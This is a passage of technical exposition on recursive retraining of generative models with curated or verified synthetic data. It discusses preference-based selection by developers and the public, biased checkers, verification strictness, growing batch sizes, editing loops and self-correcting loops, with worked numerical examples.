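Falahati and colleagues state that if the developer and the public have the same favourites, the model narrows to those favourites exponentially fast and ends up where it would with a single rater. The second selection only gets it there faster. In the earlier example with choice weights of 1, 2 and 4, one large-pool round raises C from 10% to 25% with a single curator and to 47% with two such curators in succession.

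If the developer and the public share only some favourites, the model ends up producing only the shared ones. For example, if the developer likes recipes and travel tips best and the public likes travel tips and jokes best, the model ends up producing only travel tips. Falahati and colleagues call this a "lowest common denominator" effect.

If the developer and the public have no favourites in common, the model ends up producing whichever of the developer's favourites the public likes most. For example, the developer may like long and short formal replies equally, while the public prefers jokes but finds short formal replies less tedious than long ones. The model then ends up producing short formal replies. Social choice theorists call such a rule a serial dictatorship, in which one party narrows the options to its favourites and the next party chooses among those.

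Falahati and colleagues' results suggest that, for this kind of loop, agreement between the developer and the public helps preserve variety. If the public had shared the developer's taste for recipes and travel tips, both would have survived. Yet the researchers warn against perfect agreement and suggest that some disagreement may be necessary for variety.

### Where the developer's advantage comes from

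The developer's advantage depends on how the public's picks affect the next model. Falahati and colleagues write the update as

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H_D(x)

where H_D(x) is the advantage of x over its rivals when the developer chooses. The public's reward does not appear. The public's picks do join the dataset, but the equation assumes that the developer's pools have approximately the same distribution as the current model's raw output, as if the public had selected nothing.

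Taken literally, the equation describes a loop in which the developer is the only rater. This explains why the developer prevails, but it gives the public no influence. Recipes would survive alongside travel tips, and long formal replies alongside short ones, so the equation implies neither the overlap result nor the public's refinement.

Suppose instead that the developer draws each new pool from the public's latest picks. With very large pools, each full round multiplies the share of every output in the data by both choice weights and rescales:

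new share of x ∝ old share of x · e^(r_D(x)) · e^(r_P(x))

The two exponentials multiply to give e^(r_D(x) + r_P(x)), so the loop behaves as if a single rater were selecting, with a reward equal to the sum of the developer's and the public's. It narrows to the outputs with the highest sum among those the first model can produce. Any output that both the developer and the public rate highest has the highest possible sum, which confirms the results for agreement and overlap.

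The result for conflict fails. Let a model produce three kinds of reply, with these rewards for the developer and the public:

| | Developer's reward | Public's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reply | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Joke | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Friendly explanation | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A serial dictatorship would keep only formal replies, because those are the developer's only favourite. When the developer and the public both filter the data, friendly explanations come to dominate, although they are neither side's favourite. If all types of reply start with equal shares, friendly explanations make up 58% of the data after one full round, 79% after two and 99% after five.

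Selecting first gives the developer only an early advantage. Each released model has passed the developer's filter one more time than the public's, so formal replies make up 71% of the first released model's output. Friendly explanations, however, make up 72% by the third release and 95% by the fifth. If the public filtered first, the loop would reach the same final result, because the order of multiplication does not affect the product. For large pools and two filters of fixed strength, the order therefore affects only the early rounds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models* (Falahati, 2026), a master's thesis that covers both sequential selection and mixed preferences, concludes instead that the order in which preferences apply is critical.

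The developer can still prevail if its filter is much stronger. If it applies its filter k times for each time the public applies its own, the loop maximises k · r_D + r_P. Formal replies then score 3k and friendly explanations 2k + 2, so formal replies win when k is above 2. A developer that deletes everything except its favourites would also get the result that Falahati and colleagues describe, since the public could only choose among what was left. But their model uses the Bradley–Terry rule, which always gives less popular outputs some chance of being selected.

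When outputs vary continuously, even a very strong developer filter may not bring the loop to the developer's ideal point. Suppose each side's reward is minus the squared distance from its ideal, the two ideals are a distance D apart, and the developer's filter is k times as strong as the public's. The loop then settles D/(k + 1) from the developer's ideal, which is the midpoint when the filters are equally strong and a tenth of the way towards the public's ideal when k = 9. It never settles exactly on the developer's ideal because a small step from there towards the public's ideal lowers the developer's reward very little and raises the public's much more.

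As with a single rater, keeping all the old data slows the loop without changing which kind of reply takes over. If every round adds a batch of the same size, the shares of formal replies and jokes eventually shrink roughly as 1/t^0.63, where t is the number of rounds, so ten times as many rounds reduce them only to about a quarter. The shares shrink exponentially, as in the theorems, only if new data replace old data or at least keep outweighing them.

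### Filtering in sequence and taking turns

The same three replies and rewards lead to a different outcome if the developer and the public take turns and each controls half of the choices. Starting from equal shares, the table shows the replies' shares after five large-pool rounds and in the long run.

| Who selects | Formal / joke / friendly, five rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 99.3% / 0.0% / 0.7% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
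| Developer, then public | 0.7% / 0.7% / 98.7% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| Each side half the time | 46.1% / 46.1% / 7.8% | 50% / 50% / 0% |

When the developer and the public filter outputs in sequence, their choice weights multiply; when they take turns, the weights are averaged. A reward of 3 gives a weight of about 20, a reward of 2 a weight of 7.4, and a reward of 0 a weight of 1. Suppose one side gives a formal reply a reward of 3 and the other gives it 0, while both give a friendly explanation a reward of 2. The formal reply then has a product of 20 and an average of 10.5, and the friendly explanation has a product of 55 and an average of 7.4. Filtering in sequence therefore favours an output that both sides like fairly well, while taking turns favours one that a single side likes very much.

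When the developer and the public take turns, each side makes a fixed share of the choices, which can stop its favourite from disappearing. This protection is lost when the filters act in sequence, because every output has to pass both and neither side makes any choices alone. The ratio of friendly explanations to jokes then grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every full round, however rare jokes have become.

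Two tastes can therefore preserve variety, but only if an output can enter the training set by satisfying just one of them. Variety again lowers the average reward. An even mixture of formal replies and jokes gives each side an average of 1.5, compared with 2 for friendly explanations.

### An impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also ask whether a curated loop can have three desirable properties at once when the developer and the public favour different outputs. Full coverage means that outputs only the developer favours and outputs only the public favours both keep a positive share in the long run. Symmetric influence means that swapping the two reward functions leaves the final distribution unchanged. Independence from the starting model means that the loop reaches the same final distribution from any starting model that can produce every output.

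They prove that no recursive mechanism based on Bradley–Terry choice can have all three. They conclude that a designer must accept less variety, unequal influence or dependence on the starting point.

This adds little for the loop in which the developer filters first and the public second, because the earlier theorems already rule out full coverage. The claim is also too broad for curation in general. If the two sides instead take turns equally often with very large pools, formal replies and jokes each end up as half of the output, whatever the first model's proportions, as long as it could produce all three replies. Swapping the rewards doesn't change these shares, since each reward governs half of the choices. This loop is a counterexample to the claim because it uses Bradley–Terry choice and has all three properties.

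The counterexample requires large pools. When choosing between a friendly explanation and a formal reply, the developer picks the friendly explanation 27% of the time and the public picks it 88%. If each makes half the choices, the friendly explanation wins 57% of these contests and, by symmetry, the same share against jokes. With pairwise choice, friendly explanations therefore take over even when the two sides take turns.

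A related theorem states that no asymmetric sequential mechanism can give an outcome that is unique, Pareto optimal and the same whichever filter comes first. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would be better for one side without being worse for the other. When both filters act on the data and the pools are large, the order does not affect the limit, and an output with the highest sum of rewards is always Pareto optimal. Uniqueness fails only when outputs tie for the highest sum. If the model could produce only formal replies and jokes, both sums would be 3, and the data would keep their original proportions indefinitely.

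Falahati and colleagues claim that neither side can gain by misrepresenting its preferences. That is true of a serial dictatorship, but not when the loop adds the two sides' rewards. If the developer tripled its stated rewards to 9, 0 and 6, formal replies would score 9 and friendly explanations 8. Formal replies would then take over, raising the developer's true reward from 2 to 3. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, larger rewards produce more decisive choices, so either side can gain influence by choosing more decisively than its true rewards warrant.

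### Simulations with circles and short texts

The first simulation started with 1,000 points spread evenly over a square. Each side preferred points inside a circle of radius 1. In each of 100 rounds, the developer selected 100 points from the dataset, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them and generated 200 new points. The public selected 50 of these, which joined the dataset, so the public's choices could affect what the developer saw next, unlike in the equation.

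When the two circles coincided, the points gathered inside them, and when the circles partly overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap. Falahati and colleagues report that when the circles were separate, the points gathered in the part of the developer's circle that the public liked best.

This last result is weak evidence for the developer's advantage, because the rewards ruled out a compromise. Each side's reward was 1 inside its circle, dropped to 0 just outside, and then fell by 2 per unit of distance. The separate circles had their centres 3 units apart. At the point of the developer's circle nearest the public's, the developer's reward was 1 and the public's was −2, for a sum of −1. The facing point of the public's circle had the same sum, and every point in the gap between them had a sum of −2. Adding the rewards therefore predicts a tie between the two facing edges, with nothing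 in the gap.

The developer's extra filter could hide such a tie. The simulation set the developer's selection temperature to 0.5, which doubles the effect of every reward. With a large pool, one pass through this filter would favour the developer's edge by a factor of e^6, or about 400. The released model would then produce points almost entirely at that edge, even if the dataset were evenly divided between the two edges.

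In the second simulation, the developer and the public both chose among short texts by length. The researchers began with 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. In each round, the developer selected 1,000 texts and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them, the model generated 2,000 new ones, and the public selected 1,000 of those. When both sides wanted texts of exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferred ranges overlapped, the average settled at three to four words.

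When the ranges did not overlap, the average settled at about four words, but the paper reports the developer's preferred range inconsistently. The description of the experiment says the developer preferred one to three words and the public five to six. Four words would then be a compromise outside both ranges, as the sum of rewards would suggest. The caption to the results gives the developer's range as three to four words, which would mean the developer got the length it preferred. The average also doesn't show whether most texts had about four words or the model produced a mix of shorter and longer ones.

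## Raters who check for correctness

Some curators accept or reject each output based on whether it is correct. The loop then succeeds if the model comes closer to the true distribution, whereas with curators who choose what they like, it succeeds if it pleases them. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when the curator checking for correctness is partly mistaken.

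### The acceptance rule

Yi and colleagues use linear regression, which predicts a number y as a sum of inputs x, each multiplied by a coefficient. True data follow y = x·θ\* + noise, where θ\* contains the true coefficients and the noise has standard deviation σ. The first model estimates θ\* from human data. In each round, the current model generates new values of y with fresh noise of the same standard deviation, and the developer fits the next model only to the values the checker accepts (α = 0).

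The checker has a belief about the coefficients, θ_c, and accepts a data point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and σ_c is an allowance for noise. The checker's bias, Δ = ‖θ\* − θ_c‖, is the distance between its belief and the truth. A smaller radius r (a distance, not a reward) means a stricter checker. Yi and colleagues assume that Δ is at most r. The checker answers only yes or no, so the developer never sees θ_c, and a human checker might be unable to state it.

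They simplify the mathematics by generating inputs along fixed perpendicular directions, which turns each coefficient into a separate problem of estimating an average. Suppose a plant species has an average height of 100 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model averages 100 measured plants, so its estimate is typically off by 1 cm. Later models generate heights from a bell curve around the current estimate, always with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A checker who believes the average is 101 cm, and accepts heights within 10 cm of that, keeps everything from 91 to 111 cm.

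### Less variance, more bias

Suppose a checker correctly believes that the plants average 100 cm and accepts heights from 90 to 110 cm. If the model's estimate is 102 cm, the checker rejects more tall plants than short ones. The accepted heights average about 100.6 cm, so one round removes 71% of the error. A biased checker pulls the model just as strongly towards the wrong value. If the checker believes the average is 101 cm, one round moves a model that starts at the true 100 cm to 100.7 cm.

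Theorem 3.1 combines the two effects. For a single average, the mean squared error after one round is approximately

σ² · ( m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ )

where n₀ is the number of human data points and n₁ the number of accepted outputs. The factor m₂ is the variance of the accepted outputs as a fraction of σ², and it is always below 1. The shift m₁ is how far the checker would move a perfectly accurate model, in units of σ, and it is zero if the checker is unbiased. The last factor, m₃, measures how lopsided the accepted outputs are and matters little here.

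The term m₂/n₁ is random error from the finite batch, m₁² is the error that the checker's bias adds, and the rest is mostly error left over from the human sample. Without a checker, m₂ is 1 and m₁ is 0, so retraining only adds random error to the original σ²/n₀. With the example's biased checker, m₂ is 0.29 and m₁ is 0.07. If the batch is very large, this checker reduces the mean squared error from 1 cm² to 0.59 cm², and an unbiased checker would reduce it to 0.08 cm².

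### Why the loop ends at the checker's belief

After many rounds, only the checker's belief matters. Theorem 4.1 states that after k rounds

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + random error

where θₖ is the model's estimate and ρ is a constant below 1. The random error vanishes if the accepted batches grow without limit from round to round. The proof follows the average of the accepted outputs. When the model's estimate changes by a small amount, this average changes by only a fraction of it, and the fraction equals the variance of the accepted outputs divided by σ². Any two estimates therefore move closer together in every round. They can settle only at θ_c, where the checker rejects as much on one side as on the other.

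The true coefficients do not appear in the bound. Strictness affects only ρ, so a stricter checker makes the model converge to the same point faster. The table gives the mean squared error for two checkers who both believe the correct value is 101 cm, when batches are very large.

| Round | Accepts 91–111 cm | Accepts 81–121 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 cm² | 1.00 cm² |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
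| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The strict checker's gains start to reverse after one round and the lenient checker's after three. The lowest value, 0.50, is what a developer would get by averaging the human estimate with the checker's belief, since each is off by about 1 cm. Stopping at the right round therefore combines the two, but further rounds discard the human estimate.

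The loop ends up better than it began only if the checker's bias is smaller than the first model's typical error. The first round can help even with a larger bias, up to 1.35 cm for the strict checker and 2.8 cm for the lenient one. An early improvement is therefore weak evidence that a checker is accurate enough for many rounds.

Even an unbiased checker with unlimited data needs several rounds, because each round removes only part of the error. The checker must also reject both values that are too high and values that are too low. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only the high ones, the estimate keeps reaching new lows, with no lower limit.

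A 60-round simulation confirmed the main result. A biased checker drew the estimates to its own belief, and did so faster when it was stricter. The same happened with randomly drawn inputs.

### Checking compared with taste

Selecting outputs for correctness can change a model in the same way as selecting them by preference. If a checker accepts output x with probability A(x), retraining on the accepted outputs is the large-pool update with A(x) as the choice weight. A biased checker and a rater with a fixed taste both pull the model to their own position. A rater's taste may be unrelated to the truth, but an unbiased checker pulls the model to the truth, so checking can make a model more accurate than the human data it started from.

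The result also depends on the kind of model. The plant checker in effect gives heights from 91 to 111 cm a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. A model that could express any distribution would produce only heights in that range after one round. It would then stop changing, because the checker would accept everything. Its average would stay near 100.7 cm and never reach 101 cm. Yi and colleagues' model keeps changing because each refit restores the full bell curve, so the model again produces some heights that the checker rejects.

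Fixing the spread also hides a loss of variety. The accepted heights have a standard deviation of only 5.4 cm, so a model that learned the spread from them would produce plants that are far too alike, even if the checker were right about the average. In Theorem 3.1, the variance that checking reduces measures the error of an estimate, not the variety of the outputs. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single distance from the true coefficients combines quality and diversity, which can conflict in a real generative model.

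### Handwritten digits and news summaries

For images, Yi and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that turns short lists of random numbers into pictures. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The checker was a discriminator, a program trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each numeral, they kept the 10% of images that the discriminator rated most likely to be real. Selecting within each numeral prevented the easily drawn ones from dominating the training data.

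The digits deteriorated badly and lost variety when nothing checked them. With a discriminator trained on 60,000 real images, the Fréchet inception distance improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. A VAE trained directly on those images scored better, at 17.56. When the discriminator was trained on fewer real images, performance levelled off early or even declined.

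The best discriminator in the digit experiment had learned from 120 times as many real images as the generator, so its checks brought fresh information from human data into the loop. When the generator itself started from all 60,000 images, checking still prevented collapse but brought no improvement. This fits a result in *From Collapse to Improvement*, where Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) prove that one round of retraining cannot improve an estimate without fresh information from the true distribution.

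Yi and colleagues did find a reversal in another measure, the negative evidence lower bound, which is lower when a model accounts better for real test images. In separate runs of 50 rounds, it fell until about rounds 10 to 15, then rose to about 111, compared with 92.12 for the VAE trained on all the real images. They increased the batch by 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 images each round. Larger batches sped up the early gains but led to almost the same final value. The Fréchet distance kept improving while this measure worsened, probably because the discriminator favoured clean, realistic digits over a full range of handwriting.

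In a text experiment, researchers fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on an eighth of the training data in XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and a program kept the eighth of the summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with the human-written one. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting value.

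The quality of the summaries plateaued but did not decline. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, using the same measure as the final test, so by that measure it had little bias to pass on. This meant the filter needed human-written summaries in every round, even though the model trained only on its own summaries.

### The cost of strictness

Yi and colleagues fix the number of accepted outputs, so in their theory strictness has no downside. In practice, a stricter checker accepts fewer outputs. The plant checker who accepts heights within 10 cm of the true average keeps 68% of an accurate model's outputs, but would keep only 8% with a tolerance of 1 cm.

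Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study an unbiased checker that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the true one. The inputs, which they compare to questions, vary at random, so a strict checker favours questions that the model already answers well. If the model gives nearly the same wrong answer to a question every time, the checker discards that question, and the accepted data contain little that would correct the model. Some randomness in the answers is therefore useful, because some of them are then closer to the truth than the model's usual answer.

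If the answers vary with a standard deviation s much larger than δ, and enough of them pass, each round of checking multiplies the squared error left over from the first model by at most (2/9)(δ/s)⁴, so that error shrinks very quickly. The remaining random error is at most proportional to dδs/m, where d is the number of coefficients and m is the number of answers generated per round.

A stricter checker can increase the error when developers update only some of a model's coefficients, as they often do to save computing. The frozen coefficients keep their errors, which act as extra noise in the accepted data, and a stricter checker leaves fewer examples to average out that noise. The error therefore falls and then rises as δ gets smaller.

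Sheen and Zhou tested this kind of check on human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences are. They trained a linear model on 2,048 rated pairs, used it to generate noisy ratings for other pairs, and retrained it on the generated ratings that were close enough to the human ones. An intermediate threshold for closeness gave the lowest test error, whether they updated all the coefficients or only half. Noise in the human ratings may explain why stricter thresholds also raised the error when they updated all the coefficients.

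### How accurate a checker must be

An earlier analysis asked how good a checker has to be for filtered data to help at all. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, consider a single round of training on questions with two possible answers. The checker keeps a fraction φ of the generator's right answers and a fraction ψ of its wrong ones. With unlimited data, the new model learns the right rule if the generator's error rate is below

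1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite if the error rate is above it. At this breakdown point, the accepted data contain as many wrong answers as right ones. It is 50% without a checker and 100% with a perfect one. Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time and the checker keeps 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The breakdown point is 67%, so training succeeds, although the generator is usually wrong and the checker misses almost half of its mistakes.

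Yi and colleagues object that this treats the generator's errors as random mislabelling, and they find a gradual change instead of a sudden switch. Feng and colleagues' own simulations with limited data show a similar trade-off. With one weak checker, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more, presumably because more data reduced the random error but did not correct the checker's mistakes.

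In their arithmetic experiment, they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. After training on 200,000 examples, it came within 1% of the right values for 20.2% of new matrices. When it proposed 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of the matrices, but the model often couldn't identify the right one, and its own top choice was right for only 19.2%.

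Feng and colleagues then trained new transformers on up to 10 million generated answers. Even with 10 million unchecked answers, the new model did worse than the generator, while a perfect checker nearly doubled the accuracy. To simulate imperfect checkers, they kept every right answer and a random fraction of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, where the checker still accepted about 54% of the wrong answers. Roughly two thirds of the accepted answers were wrong at that point.

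They describe this turning point as close to the generator's error rate. But an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%, for which the formula requires a checker that passes at most a quarter of the wrong answers. The formula was stricter than necessary here, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another. When a question has only two possible answers, all the wrong answers are the same and can outnumber the correct ones.

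A more capable model is not always a better checker. In a news summary experiment by Feng and colleagues, Llama-2 generated the summaries and a fine-tuned Llama-3 selected among them. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Llama-2's own selections worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original generator. Feng and colleagues attribute this gain to the additional articles, because Llama-2 could pick the ones it summarized well.

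### Learning from weak outside answers

A checker can only accept what the model produces, so a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training data. In *Escaping Collapse*, Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) add an outside source, such as human annotators, for those questions. In each round, the model tries every question k times, and a checker keeps a right answer if there is one. The outside source answers the remaining questions, and at least a fraction β of its answers must be right. All of its answers join the training data, including the wrong ones, and the developer keeps the data from earlier rounds.

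The loop still converges to a model that answers nearly everything correctly. A right answer from outside gives the model some chance of repeating it in the next round. The checker then recognises it and adds it again with full weight, and over the rounds it outweighs the wrong answers. If the outside answers have a total weight of ε in each round, Theorem 6 guarantees an error rate of at most ε after

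(log(2/ε) + 2)/β + 1

rounds, with high probability, if k is large enough. For 7,000 questions, an outside source that is right only 10% of the time and a target error of 5%, this means 58 rounds with 170 attempts per question.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The checker never makes a mistake, so the bias that determines the outcome in Yi and colleagues' loop is absent. The model also learns every training example perfectly, however little weight the example has, which is why all the outside answers of a round can together count for less than one accepted answer. The source must keep giving correct answers a fraction β of the time, even as the remaining questions get harder. The guarantee covers only the training questions.

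The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Another copy of Gemma served as the outside source and made a fixed number of attempts at the problems it received. The experiments mixed its answers using the answer key, so no annotators took part.

| Training on GSM8K | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.9% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |
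| Five rounds on unchecked outputs | 15.3% |
| Five rounds on right answers only | 37.1% |
| The same, plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% |
| The same, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% |

Most of the gain comes from checking, and outside answers add several points even when they are not concentrated on the problems the model failed. On a smaller set of Python programming tasks, outside answers raised accuracy on the training tasks but had no clear effect on test tasks. Amin and colleagues suggest that 374 training tasks may be too few for the model to generalise.

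### How much to generate in each round

Theorem 4.1 requires ever larger batches for the random error to vanish. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, work out how fast they should grow when the total budget is fixed. Their simplest model again learns the average of a bell curve with a known standard deviation σ. The checker accepts an output at distance z from the ideal value with probability e^(−z²/(2κ²)), where a smaller κ means a stricter checker. Each round then divides the model's distance from the ideal value by

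g = 1 + σ²/κ²

apart from random error. Later rounds shrink the random error of an early batch in the same way, but nothing corrects the error of the last batch. It is therefore best to spend more on later rounds, and Yang and colleagues prove that the optimal batch size grows by a factor of g per round.

If κ = σ, then g = 2 and the batches should double in size each round. If the developer can collect 10,230 accepted outputs over ten rounds, batches that double from 10 to 5,120 leave 30% as much random variance as ten equal batches of 1,023. If the checker is biased, however, larger batches only bring the model more precisely to the wrong value.

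For more general models, Yang and colleagues prove that with a constant batch size, the loop has at least a one-in-four chance of ending a fixed margin short of the optimum. The loop can approach the optimum if the batches grow, and exponential growth requires the least computation in the worst case.

An experiment tested this on mathematics problems with the language model Llama-3-8B, keeping only solutions with the right final answer. The exponential schedule started with a batch of 2,560 solutions and doubled the batch size every round. The table compares its accuracy on two harder sets of problems with that of the best of three constant and three linearly growing schedules.

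| Batch size | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Constant | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Linear growth | 40.8% | 19.2% |
| Exponential growth | 47.3% | 20.7% |

In a second experiment, a diffusion model learned to remove noise from images. Constant batches kept up at first, then plateaued and eventually made the results worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Exponential growth did best at the lower noise level, but linear growth did slightly better at the higher one, even though the researchers had searched for good exponential settings.

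## Editing drafts instead of choosing among them

Raters and checkers can only pick from what a model produces, but an editor can add something new. *Massively Multilingual Text Translation For Low-Resource Languages* (2024) describes a translation system that misspelled the Sihuas Quechua word "chaymi" as "tsaymi". If every draft contains the mistake, choosing among them cannot remove it, but a translator who corrects the spelling puts the right word into the next training set.

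### The edit map

An edit map gives, for every draft x, the probability T(y|x) that an editor turns it into y. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, retraining on edited drafts and a share α of reference data produces the model

pₜ₊₁(y) = α · p_ref(y) + (1 − α) · Σₓ pₜ(x) · T(y|x)

where the sum runs over all drafts. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Editing moves probability from one output to another, and the second can be an output that the model has never produced.

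Even rare edits can matter if selection follows. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, the curator would have given an output D a choice weight of 100, but the first model could not produce it. Suppose an editor turns 1% of the drafts of C into D and leaves all other drafts unchanged. Editing alone would take 69 rounds to convert half of C. If the curator also selects from very large pools of the edited drafts, D makes up 6% of the output after one round, 76% after two and 99% after three.

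Editing can also take a model outside its original range. Suppose a model produces numbers between 0 and 10, and its only curator prefers 50. Selection can bring the model to 10 at most. If the curator instead moves every draft a fifth of the way to 50 in each round, about 11% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. The differences between drafts shrink at the same rate, so a single editor removes variety just as a single rater does.

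### Many editors who each change a little

With many editors, the loop keeps some variety, but possibly much less than there is among the editors. A simple calculation, not taken from published work, illustrates this.

Let each output be a number, such as the length of a summary. Without a model, people would write numbers with variance V. Each draft x goes to a random editor, who would have written v alone and moves the draft a fraction s of the way there:

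y = (1 − s) · x + s · v

The editor's preference is independent of the draft, so the variance of the edited number is the sum of the two variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. If Wₜ is the model's variance in round t and there are no reference data, then

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)² · Wₜ + s² · V

Setting Wₜ₊₁ equal to Wₜ gives the value at which the variance settles:

W = V · s² / (1 − (1 − s)²) = V · s / (2 − s)

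At s = 0.2 this is 11% of the variance of unaided writing, and at s = 0.5 it is 33%. If a model starts with the full human variance and s = 0.2, its variance falls to 68% of that level after one round, 21% after five and 12% after ten. The average stays correct, so a developer who monitored only the average would not notice the loss of variance.

The variance falls because each text becomes an average of many people's preferences. At s = 0.2, the latest editor contributes 20% of the final number, the editor in the previous round 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The result has the same variance as a plain average of nine people's numbers.

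Now let a share α of every training set be unaided human writing with the same average. The variance then settles at

W = V · (α + (1 − α)s²) / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − s)²)

| Fraction of the way that editors move each draft, s | Final variance, edited drafts only | Final variance with 10% unaided writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no editing) | Same as the first model's | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 40% |
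| 0.2 | 11% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 (complete rewriting) | 100% | 100% |

With 10% unaided writing, light editing leaves less variety than no editing. Unedited outputs keep their spread, and the human data gradually restore whatever is missing. But each edit averages two values, which removes spread faster than the human data can replace it. The lowest final variance, about 32%, occurs when s is near 0.24.

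Averaging also blends opposing preferences. Suppose half of the editors prefer 0, the other half prefer 100, and each moves a draft halfway to their preferred value. In the long run, the drafts spread evenly between 0 and 100, and only a tenth lie within 5 of either preferred value. Two equal groups of raters who instead choose from very large pools of drafts can keep both favourites.

The calculation assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit, stable preferences, random assignment of drafts and the same s for everyone. The last two assumptions matter especially. If each person edits only the drafts of a personal model trained on that person's own edits, each model approaches its owner's preference, and the differences between people are fully preserved. If editors completely rewrite one draft in five and leave the other four alone, the rewritten drafts act like 20% reference data and the variance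 returns to 100%, compared with only 11% if they move every draft a fifth of the way toward their preference.

### When people decide how much to change

People edit less when a draft is good enough. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who weigh the effort of steering a system against how far its output is from what they prefer. Steering includes prompts, follow-up requests and manual edits, which matter in the model only for the information they give the system about the user's preference.

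The system starts from a distribution of what people generally want, its prior. It returns a weighted average of the prior's mean and the user's message. If the prior is a bell curve with variance σ_A², and the message has an error variance of σ_U², then the weight on the message is

σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)

Users with common tastes accept the default and make no effort. Users with more unusual tastes send more precise messages, and those furthest from the average may find it easier to work alone. Users who are just close enough to the average to accept the default end up with the output that differs most from their own taste.

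Castro and colleagues then make the users' outputs the prior for the next round. As the prior narrows, the same message has less effect. For example, if σ_A² and σ_U² are equal, the message has a weight of one half, but halving σ_A² lowers this to one third. Users must put in more effort to get the same result, and some stop trying.

The outcome depends on the users with the most unusual tastes. If everyone uses the system and no preference lies beyond some fixed distance from the average, the outputs collapse to a single point after finitely many rounds, because even the most unusual user can gain only a limited amount from steering and the effort required eventually exceeds that gain. The proof assumes a continuous, symmetric distribution of preferences. If preferences have no such limit but have finite variance, some users steer in every round, so the outputs never collapse completely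 in a finite number of rounds, though their variance may still approach zero.

This outcome is worse than in the example with a fixed s, where some variance always remains. The difference arises because users choose their effort, which can fall to zero.

If users can work without the system, the variance stays above a positive minimum in every round. In simulations, variety rose and fell in cycles. As outputs became more alike, users with unusual tastes stopped using the system, and their unaided work made the next training set more diverse. This work is a form of reference data, and it comes mainly from people whose tastes the model no longer reflects.

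### An ideal correction

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, study edits that move outputs towards the true distribution instead of an editor's taste. Their correction of strength γ replaces the current model's distribution p with

(p + γ · p\*) / (1 + γ)

where p\* is the best model that the network can express. At γ = 0 nothing changes, at γ = 1 half of the corrected data effectively come from p\*, and as γ grows without limit all of them do. The developer then trains on these data together with the original human data.

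Their theorem extends the result of Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, who required a reference share above two thirds without a curator. As before, λ is the ratio of synthetic to real data, and u measures how poorly the network can express the data. If the first model is close enough to the best one and

λ(1 + u) < (1 + γ)/(2 + γ)

then each round multiplies the bound on the parameter error by

λ(1 + u) / ((1 + γ) · (1 − λ(1 + u)))

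apart from a random error due to finite data and imperfect training. Suppose λ = 0.4, which means 71% real data, and u is negligible. The factor is 2/3 without correction and 1/3 with γ = 1. After five rounds, the bound leaves 13% of the initial error in the first case and 0.4% in the second. Gillman and colleagues call this exponentially more stable. The correction also halves the limit on the random error that builds up over many rounds.

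The required share of real data falls less sharply. For negligible u, it is 67% without correction, 60% with γ = 1, and still 50% with an arbitrarily strong correction. The 50% figure must be a limitation of the proof, because with such a correction all the synthetic data come from the best model, so adding more should do no harm. Gillman and colleagues conjecture that the conditions can be relaxed.

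In effect, the correction adds reference data. If the network can express the true distribution exactly, training on 50% real data with a correction of γ = 1 has the same effect as training on 75% real data without one. The corrector must therefore already know what the model is supposed to learn. If the correction points towards a wrong distribution, the same loop settles at a mixture of two thirds the true distribution and one third the wrong one. Without real data, it would end up at the wrong distribution, much as Yi and colleagues' loop ends at a biased checker's belief.

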